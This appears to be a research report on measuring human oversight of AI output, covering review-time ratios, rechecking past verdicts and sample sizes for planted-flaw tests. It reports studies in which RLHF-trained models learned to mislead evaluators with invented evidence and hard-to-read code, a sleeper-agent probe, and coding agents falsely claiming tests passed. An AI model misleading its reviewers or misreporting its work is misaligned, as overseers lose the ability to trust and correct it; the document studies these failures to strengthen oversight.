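The calculation requires the mean time needed to verify an output, because the total verification time has to fit into the day. The median of about fifty minutes in OpenAI's CriticGPT study is unsuitable because a few very long reviews can raise the total without changing the median. It also measures the time reviewers spent, which may differ from the time they needed.

The time needed also changes with the output. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) used simulated checks to show that a fixed checking budget is least informative when a long document contains only a few errors. If a reviewer has time to check 20 randomly chosen claims and one claim is wrong, she has a 50% chance of finding it in a document of 40 claims and a 10% chance in a document of 200. More accurate models may not solve the problem. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that verifying highly accurate output can take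 more effort, because people disproportionately miss rare errors. If the remaining errors take twice as long to find, reviewers need twice as many minutes per output to catch 90% of them.

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, gives a rough idea of how soon the ratio might pass 1. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's work, and estimated that doing the same tasks took 404 minutes. An expert who only reviewed could therefore assess about 3.7 pieces of work in the time she used to take to produce one. If AI multiplied her output by more than that, she couldn't review it all. The 109 minutes are again the time experts spent, which may not have been enough for reliable verdicts. When other experts re-rated GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, they judged the model's work better in 23% of their ratings.

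A developer with a ratio above 1 can add reviewers, produce less, or filter the output before people see it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a filter for AI-written solutions in science and mathematics, where most candidates are wrong and experts have little time. The filter rejects as many invalid solutions as possible while limiting the share of valid ones it discards. In code review, where most changes are sound, a filter should instead limit the share of flawed changes that skip human review. Published timings of experts checking AI-written proofs are hard to find, so it is uncertain how much filtering solutions lowers the ratio.

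### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review, and merging it adds the changes to the codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

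Total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount of code each reviewer had to read more than doubled.

The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues call a human review substantive if it includes a comment written by a person. The table converts their percentages into approximate counts per 100 pull requests in early 2025.

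| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Substantive human review | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

The number of substantive reviews grew by about two thirds, not much more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. We would expect this if reviewers had no more time for careful reading than before, although a reviewer can also read a sound change carefully and approve it without comment.

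In the study, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. This is elapsed time, which includes waiting, rather than working time.

Across the company, the time within which 90% of pull requests were finished peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For pull requests with a substantive human review, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase in volume. The company-wide figure fell because more pull requests skipped careful review, so a manager who watched only that figure would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

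Merge rates changed little, and the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Review may have stayed sound, perhaps because the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for. Or human review may never have caught many serious errors, so losing some of it made little difference. More errors may also have escaped without anyone having found them yet.

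Reverts are a weak test of this last possibility. Suppose programmers revert 2% of changes for unrelated reasons, such as a change of plan, and 5% of escaped errors lead to a revert within the study period. If escaped errors tripled from 1% of changes to 3%, the revert rate would rise only from 2.05% to 2.15%. The merge rate is an even weaker test, because more lenient review would itself keep it high.

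He and colleagues also found no sign that programmers had to fix AI-authored changes soon after merging them, but they checked only the first two weeks. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew about 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and it's unclear from the records whether the bugs were old or new. The researchers read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they can't rule out some loss of quality, which seems right. An engineer could learn more by carefully rechecking a few hundred of the silently approved changes.

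Data from other companies look worse. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites figures from the analytics vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual productivity. Faros has a commercial interest in the subject, and the figures don't establish that hurried review caused the incidents, but they give reason to doubt that reverts typically stay flat.

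### Other measurements of checking and working time

Review has also thinned in public code repositories. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, counted human review comments per thousand lines of code in open-source AI projects. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the others, excluding accounts that submit changes in bulk. Regular contributors were submitting a median of 183% more code. If a contributor's code output rose by that much and their comment rate fell to 46% of its earlier level, they would receive about 1.3 times as many comments as before, spread over 2.8 times as much code, so reviewers may have been working as hard as before without keeping up with the volume of code.

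Not every measure points to less scrutiny. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. He et al. found no difference in rounds at their company. Both results leave out changes that nobody reviewed.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an AI evaluation organisation. Sixteen open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, with AI allowed or forbidden at random. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards the developers believed that it had shortened them by 20%. The trial timed whole tasks, not just the checking, but reviewers' impressions of whether a tool speeds up checking could be just as wrong, so a developer should time individual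 reviews.

The trial is weak evidence of how long people take to do or check a task with later tools. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial with 96 engineers at Google, in which AI cut time on a task by about 21%, though with wide uncertainty. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported that tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new recruits 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more) (METR, 2026).

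METR considers these new figures unreliable and probably too low, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before.

Some participants also found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. Review logs can be inaccurate for the same reason, since a reviewer who switches between the output of several agents may have a change open for half an hour but look at it for five minutes.

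None of these trials isolates the time people spend checking AI output. Lijo's reanalysis of METR's first trial comes closest to measuring what checking found. Developers spent 14.9 minutes per task on fixes after review when AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes when it wasn't, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Reviewing time as an early warning

Reviewing time is worth tracking mainly because it can change before anyone discovers an escaped error. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with a substantive review had fallen by almost half while the revert rate still looked healthy. The data are also easy to collect continuously, because review software already records when people open an item and when they decide. And once a developer has measured its time to verify, it can calculate the ratio before deploying a new model. If it expects output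 to triple, it can work out how many reviewing hours it will be short.

Bodkin and colleagues would use falling review time and rising volume to decide which work auditors should examine more closely. They caution that these measures can't prove whether people still understand the work, whether the measures shift or stay stable, and that no clear threshold marks when understanding has been lost. Measured time is also easy to fake. If managers set a minimum of 18 minutes per change, reviewers can leave a window open while they do something else.

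More seriously, time is no guide to errors that a reviewer lacks the knowledge to see, however long she reads. If A is the share of errors that reviewers could ever find by reading, the curve becomes

share of errors found in t minutes = A × (1 − e^(−t/κ))

With A at 60% and κ still 7.8 minutes, reviewers find 54% of errors in 18 minutes and never more than 60%, so the time to verify at 90% accuracy is undefined. But a developer that kept using its old figure of 18 minutes per output for 240 outputs would calculate a ratio of 1, even though 46% of errors now escape. Measuring the curve again would reveal the problem, because accuracy would level off well below the target, but only if the planted flaws included the kinds of errors that reviewers now miss.

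## How well do past verdicts hold up once the truth is known?

Some errors become visible only after a reviewer has approved them, when a program crashes or another laboratory can't repeat a result. Checking old verdicts against this later evidence measures how reviewers handled the model's natural errors, which planted flaws may not resemble. Unlike review times, it can also reveal errors that reviewers lacked the knowledge to see. The main drawbacks are that the evidence arrives late and is sometimes wrong.

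### Recording verdicts so that testers can score them

For each output, the review software stores exactly what the reviewer saw, her verdict, her reasons for any rejection, the date and how confident she was. It has to lock this record immediately, because people who know how something turned out tend to remember having had doubts. When better evidence arrives, someone who hasn't seen the verdict decides whether the output was right, and testers then compare that decision with the reviewer's verdict.

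The reviewer's confidence rating helps explain why an error got through. A reviewer who was 95% sure that a wrong output was correct either didn't know enough to see the error or found the output convincing. A reviewer who was only 55% sure knew she couldn't tell and approved it anyway, perhaps because the form had no option to send it to someone else.

Testers can score a reviewer's confidence with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability that an output is right and the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if it wasn't). Lower scores are better. If a reviewer thinks an output is 75% likely to be right, her expected score is about 0.19 if she states 75% and 0.25 if she claims certainty. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

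### Where later truth comes from

The table lists the main sources with rough delays, which vary a lot between organisations.

| Source | Typical delay | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Untimed expert recheck | Days to weeks | The expert may miss the same errors as the reviewer |
| Formal proof checking | Hours to weeks | The proof covers only the properties someone specified |
| Failed replication of a research result | Months to years | A true result can fail by chance or because conditions differ |
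| Reverted code | Days to months | Programmers also undo sound changes, and leave many faulty ones in place |
| Incident | Days to years, or never | Only some errors cause visible harm, and the cause may be hard to trace |

An organisation can have an expert recheck any verdict it chooses, whereas reverts and incidents reveal only the errors that caused trouble. The expert should have some advantage over the first reviewer, such as more time, better tools or deeper knowledge. Otherwise the recheck may find little, as happened when second raters looked unaided at ChatGPT answers that others had called "flawless".

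A single failed replication doesn't establish that the original reviewers were wrong, because an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect will miss it one time in five.

Formal proof looks like the most reliable source. A theorem prover is a program that checks that code has a stated property for every possible input, not just the ones someone thought to test. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language suited to such proofs, and the prover confirmed all 49,280 properties it had to check.

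An agent had swapped two fields in the step that produces encryption keys, and the code still passed every proof. When the team tried it with OpenSSH, a widely used program for secure connections, the two computers made their initial connection but the first encrypted message failed. The proof was valid, but nobody had specified the property that the code violated. A reviewer who had approved this code would have counted as right until that test.

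*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), in which AI agents also wrote formally verified software, likewise describes the specifications and the tools that enforce them as the less reliable part. If a developer relies on proofs, people no longer need to check every line of code, but they still have to check the specifications, and those verdicts need scoring too.

### Rechecking approvals as well as rejections

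Rejected work often gets a second look because its author disputes the verdict, but approved work rarely does. Suppose reviewers have given 1,000 verdicts, 900 approvals and 100 rejections. Experts recheck a random 50 of the rejections and confirm 40, so about 80% of the rejections were right. That figure doesn't measure how many errors reviewers missed, because those errors are in the 900 approvals, which the experts didn't recheck.

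The experts then recheck a random 90 of the 900 approvals and find that 9 were wrong. At that 10% rate, about 90 of all the approvals were wrong. Scaling up both samples gives estimates for the full set of verdicts.

| | Wrong outputs | Sound outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Approved | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is 80 / 170, or 47%, so reviewers missed more than half of the errors. The false alarm rate is 20 / 830, or 2.4%. Together, the two rates give a d' of about 1.9. These reviewers can tell flawed from sound work fairly well but are very reluctant to reject anything, so clearer instructions might help them more than training would.

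The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only nine errors. The 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong approvals runs from about 5% to 18%, which implies a detection rate between about 33% and 62%.

Testers can get more from the same effort by rechecking doubtful approvals more heavily, as long as they correct for it afterwards. Suppose reviewers gave 700 of the approvals with high confidence and 200 with low confidence. Experts recheck 45 of each and find 3 and 10 errors. The right estimate treats the groups separately:

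700 × 3/45 + 200 × 10/45 ≈ 47 + 44 = 91 escaped errors

Pooling the samples would give 13 errors in 90 approvals, and an estimate of 130 errors. The same mistake can be harder to notice, for example when experts choose which approvals look worth rechecking.

### An experiment in which approval rose and detection fell

In a laboratory, researchers can know the truth about every output from the start and withhold it from the reviewers, which removes the delay and the need for sampling. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used this method to test whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's errors harder to catch.

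The study used two tasks. In the first, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Three to five people with no time limit had previously established the right answer. In the second, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average. The models, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs, had about 7 billion parameters each, which was small even then.

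The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using a different reward model for each. One reward model imitated people's verdicts on this task, and the other was based on the general preferences of users of a public chatbot site. For programming, the researchers watched reviewers work and saw that they usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

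They recruited 35 evaluators from the freelance platform Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had 3 minutes to judge each answer. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had 10 minutes to judge each program and could run the code. For each task, the evaluators judged the model's outputs on 250 questions, before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them.

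Training raised approval substantially in all three setups, but correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that in the setup with the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8. Wen and colleagues report that the "false positive rate", the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, rose by 24.1 points on questions with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on programs. The detection rate is 100% minus the false positive rate, if an "unsure" verdict counts as a flag.

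| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Detection rate | 59.0% → 34.9% | 53.3% → 29.8% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The detection rates come from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the decline isn't due to a change in which questions it got wrong.

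Laziness doesn't explain the decline either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs written after its training (558 seconds, up from 540). Someone watching approval rates and review times would have seen nothing wrong. The decline was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, making more mistakes after the model's training.

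The outputs suggest why evaluators missed errors. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training its inventions were more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers more consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and its faulty programs often passed all of them. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

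Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity. An earlier probe had scored 99.3%, on a scale where guessing gives 50%, at detecting the bad code of a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the errors of the trained programming model, which nobody had set out to make misleading. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a detector which works on deliberate deception will also work on the unintended kind.

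The study's confidence ratings are less useful than its verdicts because evaluators could earn more by overstating their confidence. For programs, a correct verdict earned $9 if the evaluator had claimed certainty and $4 if they had claimed 75% confidence, while a wrong one earned $1 and $2 respectively. An evaluator who was 60% sure could therefore expect $5.80 for claiming certainty and $3.20 for claiming 75%. The researchers warn that this isn't a proper scoring rule.

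### Doubts about that experiment, and later work

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, argues that the original study's training setup was faulty. The reward models saw the question, the two choices and the argument, but not the passage, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. The question-answering model saw so little of each passage that it couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases, but it could still learn to sound correct.

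Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer version of Llama and let it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They tested only the setup with the general reward and didn't repeat the human study. Cut-off prompts affected about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if the flaws explained most of the effect there. Wen's team told them it had limited the information on purpose, because real reviewers can't check long documents either.

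The critique considerably weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, and the size of the effect probably wouldn't carry over to a well-run pipeline. But people still approved more of the trained model's outputs while catching fewer of its errors, and the researchers could see this only because they had the right answers. A developer with a bug in its own training setup could have the same problem.

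Later work suggests the same problem but does not repeat the human test. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after this kind of training, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating from evaluators, a much larger share than before. Empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language also became more common on a benchmark of marketplace conversations. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulated hindsight as a remedy, which applies the idea of delayed ground truth to training. A repeat of the original human study with current models is hard to find, so the current size of the effect is unknown.

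### Leaked passwords that nobody mentioned

Outside the laboratory, researchers need a kind of error that they can identify reliably afterwards. Login credentials are a good choice, because a password or access key in public code is either real or not. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) examined 4,022 pull requests by AI coding agents, looking at files where security mistakes do the most damage. They report that automated and human review missed 81.1% of the genuine credentials before the code was merged.

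Two language models flagged 294 items as possible credentials, but only 74 were genuine, and 60 of those (81%) drew no warning. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 71% to 88%. The models also miss some security problems, so the true number of leaks may be higher.

The number of misses is also uncertain. On their conference poster, Sakib and colleagues label the 60 cases "silently removed". If a reviewer noticed a password and had it deleted without writing a comment, the record would look the same as if nobody had noticed. All 14 recorded warnings came from automated tools, so the study has no recorded case of a person catching a leaked credential.

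The study is also only partly about AI errors, because people introduced 50 of the 74 credentials (67.6%) and agents introduced the other 24. Even if all 50 of the credentials introduced by people went unmentioned, at least 10 of the agents' 24 did too, so the miss rate for the agents' own leaks could be anything from 42% to 100%. Sakib and colleagues suggest that developers may have become less vigilant, but they would need a comparison with similar work done without agents to establish that.

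### Errors in published papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) rechecked 2,500 papers that had passed peer review at two leading AI conferences and a journal. A checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and a second pass removed doubtful findings. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

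The study is unusual in also checking its checker. Members of the team examined 316 flagged mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. They then planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60%. Applying both corrections gives

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 mistakes per paper

This is only a rough figure. All 60 papers contained at least one mistake that the checker considered potentially serious, so the share of correct flags may differ in other papers. The study's own authors confirmed the mistakes. Planted mistakes may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

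Most of the mistakes were minor, and reviewers may reasonably have ignored them. The checker flagged at least one potentially serious mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on where the papers had appeared. These mistakes are more likely to be errors that reviewers missed.

The average number of mistakes flagged per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Overworked reviewers may have missed more mistakes, or the writers may have made more. The study covered only the published versions of accepted papers, so it can't separate these explanations or give a detection rate. Running the same checker on the submitted and published versions of each paper would help, because mistakes that disappear in between are ones that a reviewer or the writers caught.

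### What a record of noticed failures leaves out

Many organisations do no rechecks and rely on complaints instead. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what is in effect a very large complaints record. Across 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with a coding agent, they found 16,118 episodes where the agent departed from what the developer asked for or wanted. They counted an episode only if the developer corrected the agent or objected in the conversation.

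The researchers say the data leave out failures that developers fixed silently. The data also leave out every failure that nobody noticed during the session, which changes how some of the results should be read. In 22.6% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, for instance by falsely claiming that a test had succeeded. That figure includes only the false claims that developers recognized as false, because a claim they believed wouldn't be in the data.

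The number of episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents may have improved, or developers may have been watching less closely, and the record alone doesn't show which. Episodes were also less than half as frequent when developers gave an agent commands in a terminal as when they worked with one inside a code editor (0.051 and 0.132 per message). The same doubt applies here, because people probably delegate more in the terminal and see less of what the agent does.

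Missing cases also distort the recorded mix of failures, because developers object to some kinds more readily than others. Suppose an agent breaks an instruction 100 times and writes faulty code 100 times, and developers object to 80 of the broken instructions but only 30 of the coding faults. Broken instructions will then make up 73% of recorded failures but only 50% of actual ones. Tang and colleagues expect a similar distortion, since developers often fix minor coding faults in the editor without comment.

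In 90.7% of episodes, the conversation also doesn't show whether anyone resolved the problem. Among the rest, 91.5% required the developer to push back, but that share is high partly because the definition excludes mistakes that the agent corrected before anyone objected.

*SWE-chat* (2026), which supplied more than a quarter of the sessions, reports that users typically caught errors only when they inspected the output. It also reports results from an automated scanner, which applies the same standard whether or not the developer was paying attention. By that standard, code written almost entirely by agents introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code written by people alone, though scanners can raise false alarms and miss vulnerabilities.

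### When the "truth" is wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers have widely used to compare models. Each problem comes with tests for checking whether a solution is correct. Before publishing the set in 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems, and removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company re-examined the 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any fault they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In one, the tests rejected many valid solutions because they required a specific function name that the problem description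 never mentioned.

These 82 problems are escaped errors, because three experts had passed each of them. At least 16% of the full set is therefore faulty, even if the other 362 problems are all sound. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to all 500 problems, because OpenAI chose ones that its model kept failing, and faulty tests are a common reason for failure.

That choice also limited which faults the audit was likely to find. Tests that reject correct solutions are concentrated among the problems that models fail, while tests that accept wrong solutions are more likely to be among the problems that models pass, which OpenAI didn't audit. An organisation that rechecks only rejections has the same gap in its evidence. OpenAI also had some interest in finding that the tests were at fault for its model's failures, though the engineers' examples are convincing and the research institute Epoch AI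 now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit, which estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. OpenAI withdrew its endorsement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

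If testers had scored code reviewers against tests like these, a reviewer who rightly approved a valid solution would have received an escaped error on her record. Testers can correct for this on average if they know how reliable their later evidence is. Let D be the share of wrong outputs that the recheck identifies as wrong, and F the share of sound outputs that it wrongly condemns. Then

true share wrong = (share the recheck calls wrong − F) / (D − F)

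In the earlier example, the experts who rechecked approvals judged 10% of them wrong. If the experts identify only 80% of wrong outputs and never mark sound ones as wrong, the true share is 12.5%. Reviewers then missed about 112 errors, and their detection rate falls from 47% to 42%. If the experts also mark 5% of sound outputs as wrong, the true share is 6.7%, reviewers missed about 60 errors, and their detection rate is 57%. (Both detection rates use the recheck results for rejections without correction.) Testers can estimate D and F by adding planted flaws and vetted sound items to the recheck, as Bianchi and colleagues planted mistakes to test their checker.

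### Errors that surface late or never

Evidence that surfaces without a deliberate search takes time to accumulate, so recent verdicts nearly always look better than old ones. Suppose 100 errors escaped review in January and another 100 in August, and each month 5% of those still hidden come to light. By October, 37 of the January errors would be known after nine months, but only 10 of the August errors after two. A manager comparing these totals would think that review had improved a great deal, even though the same number of errors had escaped. A fair comparison uses verdicts of the same age, for example by counting only the errors that surfaced within two months of each verdict.

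Some errors never surface. A security hole may stay in a product that nobody attacks, and a wrong answer may influence a decision whose outcome nobody can trace back to it. This is one reason the flat revert rate at the company that doubled its output was weak reassurance. Organisations could still use incidents to follow trends if the share of errors that surface stayed constant, but that share probably falls as models improve and their remaining errors become subtler. Reported incidents could then decline even as more errors escaped.

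Random expert rechecks avoid part of this problem because they can find errors that haven't caused visible trouble. But they can't find an error that no available expert would recognise. So for work beyond what anyone can check, the number of errors a recheck finds is a lower limit on the number that escaped, even after adjusting the count using planted flaws.

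## How much testing is needed to notice a decline?

If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted flaws one month and 41 of 50 the next, they may have got worse, or the drop may be due to chance. The fewer flaws the testers plant, the harder it is to tell which.

### The uncertainty in a single result

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. For a detection rate, the Wilson interval is a good choice. If reviewers catch a share p of n planted flaws, and z is 1.96, its two ends are

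(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 45 of 50, it runs from about 79% to 96%. The table shows how slowly it narrows when reviewers always catch 90%.

| Planted flaws | Caught | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

Many people use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which works well only for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated scores with known true values. With 100 items, its "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If reviewers catch all 50 flaws in a test, the simple interval has zero width, which implies certainty that no reviewer would ever miss one. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

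Even if reviewers catch all 100 planted flaws, their true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. If the true miss rate is m, reviewers catch all of n flaws with probability (1 − m)^n, which for 100 flaws falls to 5% when m is about 3%. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n after n tests without a miss. A developer that wants to show a miss rate below 1% therefore needs about 300 planted flaws and no misses.

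Sensitivity (d') is uncertain too, because it depends on two measured rates. Reviewers who catch 45 of 50 flaws and wrongly flag 5 of 50 sound items have a d' of about 2.6, with an interval from roughly 1.9 to 3.2.

### How many planted flaws a test needs

Before testing, a developer has to choose the size of decline it wants to notice and how often it will accept being wrong. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a formula for comparing a measured proportion with a fixed standard. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real decline (the test's power), the number of flaws needed is

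N = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the normal detection rate and p₁ the lower rate the developer wants to notice. The test is one-sided, since nobody needs an alarm when detection improves. For a fall from 90% to 75%, the calculation is

[(1.645 × 0.30 + 0.84 × 0.433) / 0.15]² ≈ 33

Noticing a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 250 flaws. A decline one third the size takes over seven times as many, because the formula for the required number divides by the square of the difference.

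The formula is an approximation, and 33 flaws are too few for it to be reliable. NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?* suggests having at least five expected catches and five expected misses, but reviewers with a 90% detection rate would miss only about three of 33. An exact calculation shows that an alarm at seven or more misses would detect a fall to a 75% detection rate about 75% of the time, not 80%. NIST's suggested correction, which adds 1/(p₀ − p₁), raises the number of flaws to 40. An alarm at eight or more misses would then detect the fall 82% of the time, with a false alarm chance of about 4%.

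The formula also treats the normal rate as known exactly. If the developer has to estimate that rate from an earlier test, the earlier and current results are both uncertain. The developer then needs about 80 flaws in each period to notice a fall from 90% to 75%, or about 540 in each to notice a fall from 90% to 85%.

### Small teams and rare, severe errors

The twelve reviewers in the earlier example checked 240 outputs a day. At the suggested low rate of one planted flaw per 200 outputs, they would see 1.2 planted flaws a day. Collecting 40 would take about 33 working days, and collecting 250 would take about ten months. A team of three that checks 60 outputs a day would need more than six months to collect 40 and more than three years to collect 250, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

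Measuring each reviewer separately takes even more data. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. When the average detection rate was below 90%, about 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences in skill rather than chance. When nearly all screeners catch nearly every threat, their scores are too similar to tell them apart.

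A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but Buser and colleagues advise at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the result has consequences for the person. By the standard formula they used, 0.8 would take about 170 threats and 0.9 about 390. The airport projected a threat onto 2.9% of bags, and its average screener saw around 400 a year, so these numbers are feasible there. A programmer who reviews ten changes a day, with one in 200 planted, would see only about twelve planted changes a year, so a developer could measure the team's performance but not each programmer's.

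Tracking rare misses takes a lot of work, even for a large team. Noticing that the miss rate has doubled from 10% to 20% takes about 70 planted flaws, but noticing a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 790. A developer would want a miss rate as low as 1% for severe errors, which are also the hardest to plant convincingly and safely. Using delayed ground truth doesn't avoid this work. If 1% of approved outputs are wrong, experts must recheck about 790 approvals to notice a rise to 2%, which takes around 660 hours at fifty minutes each.

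A developer with fewer tests than this can still notice a large drop in the detection rate. Reviewers who normally catch 99% of severe flaws would miss two out of ten less than 1% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for that result. But ten catches out of ten is weak evidence that reviewers are still catching 99%, because they would get that result about a third of the time if their detection rate had fallen to 90%.

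### Repeated tests of the same flaw

These calculations assume that the tests are independent. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, show how far the apparent number of tests can exceed the number of independent tests. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare and made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had an implausible jump in risk at a certain age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

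OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited each model three times in separate sessions. It could query a model for predictions but couldn't inspect its internals, and it wasn't told which models had planted flaws. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. If the runs were independent, the Wilson interval would be about 88% to 99%.

However, the three runs on a model always agreed. Astra found 23 of the flaws every time and the remaining one never. Repeating an audit therefore gave no new information about whether Astra could find that flaw. Liu and Yang corrected for this with the effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would be equally informative:

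effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of results, m is the number per flaw and ρ is the correlation between results for the same flaw. With ρ = 1, the 72 runs gave only as much information as 72 / (1 + 2 × 1) = 24 independent runs, and the interval widened to between 80% and 99%.

(The 96% also says nothing about false alarms. In 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw, Astra reported at least one problem, though many of these were small irregularities that the models really had.)

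The same correction applies when several people review the same planted flaw, because most reviewers will tend to miss an obscure flaw and hardly any will miss an obvious one. If ten reviewers each check the same five flaws and the correlation is 0.3, their 50 verdicts are only as informative as about 14 independent ones. If 45 of the 50 are correct, the interval runs from about 64% to 98%, instead of the 79% to 96% it would be if the verdicts were independent. Writing more flaws helps much more than adding reviewers, which barely helps. Even a thousand people checking those five flaws would equal only about 17 independent tests.

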